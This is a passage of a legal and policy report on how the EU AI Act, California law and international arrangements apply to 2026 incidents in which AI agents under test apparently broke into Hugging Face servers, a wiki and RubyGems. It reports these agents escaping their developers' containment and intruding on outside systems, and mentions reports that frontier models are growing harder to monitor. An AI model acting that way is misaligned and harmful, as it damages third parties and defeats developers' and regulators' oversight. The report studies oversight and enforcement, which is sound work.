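- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The cost of investigating and rebuilding servers might count as harm to property, but the Act does not specify whether damage to data or software is enough.

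Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the same agents had entered a server that held no personal data and left it undamaged, none of the four kinds of harm listed above would clearly fit, even though the intrusion would still have shown that the developer could not contain its model.

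OpenAI reported this break-in but not the one at RubyGems, and Euractiv infers that the company may interpret its duty to report narrowly. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that reports a doubtful case therefore takes little legal risk, though it may still fear the publicity.

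California officials said the break-in did not meet their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This means OpenAI reported to Brussels an event that its home state's frontier-model law did not require it to report.

The Act's deadline is "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The code also makes the Hugging Face case clearer for signatories, because it names cybersecurity breaches separately. But the code is voluntary, and a company that did not sign it can argue from the Act's definition alone.

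The wiki does not fit any of these categories well. Nobody stole anything, and nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis (2026), who trains companies in compliance, argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the event probably did not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Hennis adds that signatories to the code have to consider "near misses" when they reassess their safety measures, but the code does not require them to report each one to the AI Office. An agent that escapes without doing damage is the obvious example, and regulators would learn a lot from hearing about it.

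A deadline that starts when the provider learns of an incident also rewards poor monitoring. A company that takes two months to notice what its agents did can report it two months later. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the developers, the companies that the agents attacked and government testers. It also criticises the EU rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report, which lets the developer largely decide what the AI Office learns about the causes. In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed further cases.

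### Whether to interpret the Act or amend it

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, including testing like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo, who thinks that research and testing before a company puts a model to internal use are probably outside the Act. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), because the exemption would cover little if testing a model could by itself place it on the market.

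Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. He says a case-by-case approach is "not enough for legal certainty" and that the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. He also argues that the risk "materializes with technological availability", not with release.

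Deciding case by case has an advantage, because developers could arrange their tests and European offices to fall outside any precise boundary the Commission published. But a developer with five days to report a breach cannot wait for the Commission to decide whether the Act applied to the test.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, thinks the Act is no longer enough for frontier models, particularly because of their hacking abilities, and that the AI Office has too few tools. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the legal powers exist but that the AI Office lacks resources and political backing. They disagree partly about enforcement, which matters only if the Act covers the incident. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on whether it does. He attributes the difficulty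 to the Act's origin in product law, which relies on the moment when a product reaches the market.

Gori also draws a comparison with the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Under liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. If an AI agent escapes, this raises the question of whether that defence should depend on the developer not wanting the escape or on what it did to prevent it. The second test suits frontier models much better. Almost no developer wants its agents to attack strangers, so a defence based on intention would nearly always succeed.

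Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators could use the existing rules without redefining the market. They could check whether signatories are keeping the commitments in the code of practice, and say what they expect after an incident, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

An amendment would have to deal with territory as well as timing. If legislators only deleted the testing exemption, a model tested only in California would still have no link to the EU. They could instead cover any unreleased model whose developer already sells other models in the EU, or any test that foreseeably affects systems there. The second option would resemble the qualified effects test in *Intel*, and developers would argue about whether they could have foreseen a particular escape. After the incidents of 2026, they would find it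 difficult to claim that escapes in general were unforeseeable.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in but before the wiki and RubyGems cases became public. It began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, asking how they secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor use after release.

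OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, following Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected organisations based in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules", without naming any company.

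On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. But a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So as of 6 December, there was no formal investigation.

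Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies' lawyers will probably cite Article 2(8) in response, and legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act applies to incidents during testing. The Commission would have an easier case against Anthropic if one of the models involved was on the EU market at the time. Against OpenAI, it would probably have to rely on internal use in the EU, a shared pre-training run, or evidence from the break-in about how OpenAI manages risks for its released models.

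The Commission could also act without deciding whether the Act covers a model under test. Both companies have duties for models they already sell in the EU, and a provider can face a fine for giving the AI Office incomplete information. The Commission could therefore act if the replies to the October requests left out something important.

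## Enforcing the rules against companies abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, where European Commission officials cannot search an office or seize a server. If the Commission decides that either company broke the *EU AI Act*, it has to rely on the company's interests in Europe, such as customers, subsidiaries and bank accounts. Article 88 gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the AI Office enforces them on its behalf.

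### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The representative checks that the provider has written the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

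Delivering documents in a foreign country can provoke a diplomatic protest, but the AI Office can avoid this by writing to the provider's representative in an EU city such as Vienna or Dublin. It cannot collect a fine from the representative, because the Commission can fine only the provider.

### Requests for information and model evaluations

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A provider that refuses, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% of turnover for these breaches, but the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single cap for all the breaches it covers. In practice, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*,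 the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly if a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how much access officials can demand. They can ask for the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. They can also make the provider turn off logging, so that it cannot see which tests they run and prepare for them next time.

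The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous twelve months. This may be awkward because there are few qualified evaluators, according to Christoph, and AI developers hire many of them.

Officials in Brussels can remotely evaluate a model hosted in a data centre in Oregon. But the provider has to give them access, and if it refuses, the Commission can only fine it.

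### Whether the Commission can take a model off the market

Sources disagree about whether the AI Office can remove a model from the EU market. Scannell, the William Fry lawyer who thinks the office has too few tools, says it cannot. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that Brussels can cut companies off from the EU market.

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93* explains the disagreement. The Commission "may request" that a provider do any of the following:

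- (a) take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- (c) restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can oblige a provider to withdraw a model, but it cannot withdraw the model itself. National authorities have a more direct power over dangerous AI systems, because they can prohibit a system on their own market. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request under Article 93, and the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes these requests as a way of making the Act's obligations enforceable. The Commission's inability to withdraw a model itself makes little difference to a company that wants to keep its European business, but Scannell is right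 about companies that don't mind an unpaid fine.

Point (a) of the list strangely leaves out Article 55, which sets out the special duties for systemic-risk models. If the Commission wants a provider to contain such a model better, it apparently has to evaluate the model first and rely on point (b). Oddly, point (c) is the most drastic measure but requires no evaluation, so the Commission has to show only that the request is necessary and appropriate.

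The July regulation also lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures against a provider, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A provider would have grounds to challenge such an order. The AI Act itself does not empower the Commission to order interim measures against model providers, and the Commission adopted the July regulation under articles that let it settle the details of evaluations and fining procedures. The Commission could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases although the legislation did not mention them. Article 101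 of the AI Act does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to fine the provider for the underlying breach.

Withdrawal works best for models the provider hosts, because the provider can block European customers within hours. It achieves little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

The European Commission would rather settle most cases before it needs these enforcement powers. Its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical talks with providers as its first choice. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It can reopen the proceedings if the provider breaks them.

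### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, it equals 7.5% of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

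Article 101 does not lower the cap on fines for small companies. A start-up with €10 million in sales could in theory receive a fine larger than its annual turnover, though the fine must be proportionate. Fast-growing companies benefit because the cap is based on the preceding year's turnover. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, a fine imposed during that year could not exceed €150 million.

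Because worldwide turnover counts, a company's American and Asian sales increase its maximum European fine. If the €20 billion company earns €1 billion in the EU, the largest possible fine equals 60% of its annual European sales. Such a company might consider leaving the EU, but that would not cancel a fine for past violations.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act from the day a breach ends. Each formal step in an investigation, even a request for information, restarts this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

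Timing could matter in the OpenAI case, because the Hugging Face break-in happened before Article 101 applied. The EU Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, so OpenAI could argue that no penalty applied in July. The Commission would probably rely on failures that continued into August, such as inadequate risk assessment.

Inside the EU, national courts and bailiffs can enforce a Commission fine much like a court judgment, including against the company's bank accounts and money its European customers owe it. Outside the EU, the fine is very hard to collect. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and New York's statute on foreign money judgments expressly excludes them.

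### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm acts as an authorised representative for model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

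The Commission did not name the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's interview with Virkkunen suggests that there were two groups of recipients, although public accounts often describe a single safety questionnaire sent to more than 30 companies. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

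Some developers of the most advanced models received the questions about security, outside testing and monitoring. The Commission asked, for example, how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had not sent these questions to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

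The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were more specific. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A regulator without inspectors on site depends on the companies for most of these answers. Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have therefore asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers declare, such as their computing power use and test results.

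The number of people available to do this is small, and published figures measure different things:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* | Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| The same reply | AI safety unit | More than 40 |
| The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, July 2026 | Unit that evaluates the most advanced models | 36 |
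| McNeil, 31 July 2026 | Additional staff for monitoring AI companies | 38 |
| The New York Times, September 2026, in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* | AI safety unit | About 40 |

The 38 additional people probably went to other parts of the AI Office or had not all started by September, since the safety unit would otherwise have had nearly 80 staff. Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on its scientific panel, which has 60 independent members.

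### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

All these powers depend on the company having something to lose in Europe. Clearview AI, a New York company, is an example of one that does not. It collected billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media, and it sells police forces a search engine that matches a face against them. It has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. Several European authorities found that it had broken data protection law, and they relied mostly on the GDPR's monitoring rule.

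| Authority | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | About £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches |

The EU fines total nearly €96 million, not counting a possible additional Dutch penalty. Clearview is not known to have paid any of them. In 2023 the Austrian authority ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that ignores fines is unlikely to comply.

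Clearview appealed only against the British fine. In October 2023 a British tribunal overturned it, ruling that British data protection law did not cover the activities of foreign states. Clearview's customers by then were police and security bodies outside the UK and the EU. The UK's Upper Tribunal reversed this decision in October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape the law just because its customers are foreign governments, and that the monitoring rule can apply to a company whose data processing helps its customers monitor people. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of Clearview's appeal.

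The ruling matters for other companies that supply information about people to others. The Singapore company that scores tenants, for example, would find it harder to argue that only the landlord monitors the tenants. The ruling did not help the British regulator collect money in New York.

Authorities and campaigners have tried other ways to put pressure on Clearview. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations not to use it. Such measures work because the authorities have jurisdiction over the users, and they help to keep Clearview out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans' faces from its database. The Dutch authority also said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy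 group, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A conviction could matter to managers who want to travel to Europe, even if the company never pays its fines.

American plaintiffs have achieved more. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric data law by agreeing to stop selling its face database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $50 million at the time.

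Frontier developers are much easier to reach than Clearview. The AI Act's model duties apply only to providers with a model on the EU market, and these companies normally have European customers and income. The Clearview problem is more likely with the output rule, which national authorities would have to enforce, because it can cover a company in Lagos or Toronto that sells and owns nothing in the EU.

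### Tariff threats and withheld models

A company with assets in Europe is easier to fine, but its home government may retaliate. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Such tariffs would hit European exporters with no connection to AI. The US government has also targeted individuals. In December 2025 it barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms.

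The Irish member of the European Parliament Michael McNamara told Bertuzzi, in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, that Washington may also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. The Commission has not yet taken a decision against a model provider under the Act, so it is too early to say whether the threats have worked. The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission will accept a confrontation. But the New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the possible geopolitical consequences.

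A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. Bertuzzi expects that some of the most advanced models may arrive in the EU a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work. Such a delay does European users little harm. If a company withholds a model altogether, the AI Act's duties for that model do not apply, yet a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities, so the EU has few models of its own to use instead.

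### The wait for Mythos

The case of Anthropic's Mythos model showed how little the Commission could do before August. European officials wanted to examine the model's hacking abilities after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

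OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its new model with similar abilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company, said it also wanted to help member states defend their infrastructure. The offer suggests that competition between developers can sometimes get regulators access that they cannot yet order. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, according to The Next Web. At the end of July, however, the AI Office and its outside evaluators reportedly still had trouble getting access to some frontier models.

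A Commission spokesperson had promised in May that the AI Office would get access to Mythos, if necessary, once its powers began. That was a little too confident, because Article 92 applies only to models that the Act covers, and Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners. If none of them was in the EU, the Commission could not have relied on the article.

Under the US government's June is-informed letter, Anthropic needed a licence to show Mythos to Commission officials, but the government withdrew the requirement before the AI Office's powers took effect. If the requirement had remained, the Commission could have fined Anthropic for refusing access, and the US government could have punished it for granting access. This would have been a real conflict of duties, unlike the one American pulp exporters alleged in *Wood Pulp*.

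The Commission could take the American order into account, since a fine requires intention or negligence and must be proportionate. But sparing Anthropic a fine would not have let officials examine the model. The secret American framework for reviewing new models could cause the same problem if it limits what developers may share with foreign governments.

### What California can do

California can enforce its rules against OpenAI directly, without the indirect methods Europe needs. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical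 safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

The officials thought the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, but California could act without relying on the reporting duty. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

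Because OpenAI has its headquarters in California, the court in this case does not have to decide whether an unreleased model was on the EU market, a question that lawyers in Brussels debate. The court can order OpenAI to hand over internal records and make its executives testify under oath. If the company disobeys an order, a judge can hold it in contempt. If the state wins money, it can collect the money from OpenAI's American bank accounts.

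A home government also has influence when a company needs its approval. Before OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where it is registered, obtained commitments about safety and the control its non-profit parent would keep.

California's position has limits too. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the AI Act would allow up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, though a lawsuit on other grounds may bring larger sums. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California sues to protect its own public. Hugging Face's staff in Paris may benefit from a judgment, but no European authority can make California bring a case or set the terms of a settlement. A Chinese developer with no assets in the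 United States would be as hard for California to reach as Clearview is for the Dutch.

### Agreements between states

Governments could reduce these problems by agreeing on common rules or by helping to enforce each other's. Most current proposals concern common principles and monitoring, with little on enforcement.

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk's October newsletter reports that 20 other countries have signed the initiative and that the EU supports it. The United States opposes international regulation, and Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Signing the initiative does not oblige a country to do anything. If the signatories created the body by treaty, they could promise to give it information, but a developer would have to cooperate only if its own country turned that promise into law. Most frontier developers would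 therefore not have to cooperate unless the United States and China joined.

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. The three groups that wrote to EU leaders want the EU to support it.

Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so its membership is much better suited to the problem. But G20 agreements are political promises that no court enforces, and Britain has no general AI statute that would turn such principles into duties for companies.

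Christoph describes a network of national AI institutes that is developing shared methods for testing models and documenting the results. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. The methods are voluntary, but they could help enforcement, because a regulator can more easily act on another country's test if both accept the testing method.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Whom it would bind |
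|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian monitoring body | Proposal with 20 other signatories | Nobody yet; a treaty could bind the states that joined it |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | G20 governments, politically but not legally |
| Network of national AI institutes | Active | Nobody |
| Council of Europe's AI convention | Not yet in force | States that ratify it, with exemptions for national security and defence |

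Virkkunen says the EU is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with American legislators, though she expected it to take time. A change in Congress alone may not be enough, because treaties and federal laws generally need the president's cooperation, although a two-thirds majority in both chambers can override a veto of a law.

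Countries could begin helping one another enforce their AI rules before they agree on common ones. Securities regulators offer a model. Under a 2002 arrangement, more than 120 of them obtain documents and testimony for one another's investigations. The arrangement is not legally binding, but a regulator can join only if its own law lets it collect and share the evidence. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the AI Office could ask an American counterpart to question a developer's engineers in San Francisco. The nearest counterpart would be California's attorney general, because no federal agency has general powers over how developers manage the risks of their models.
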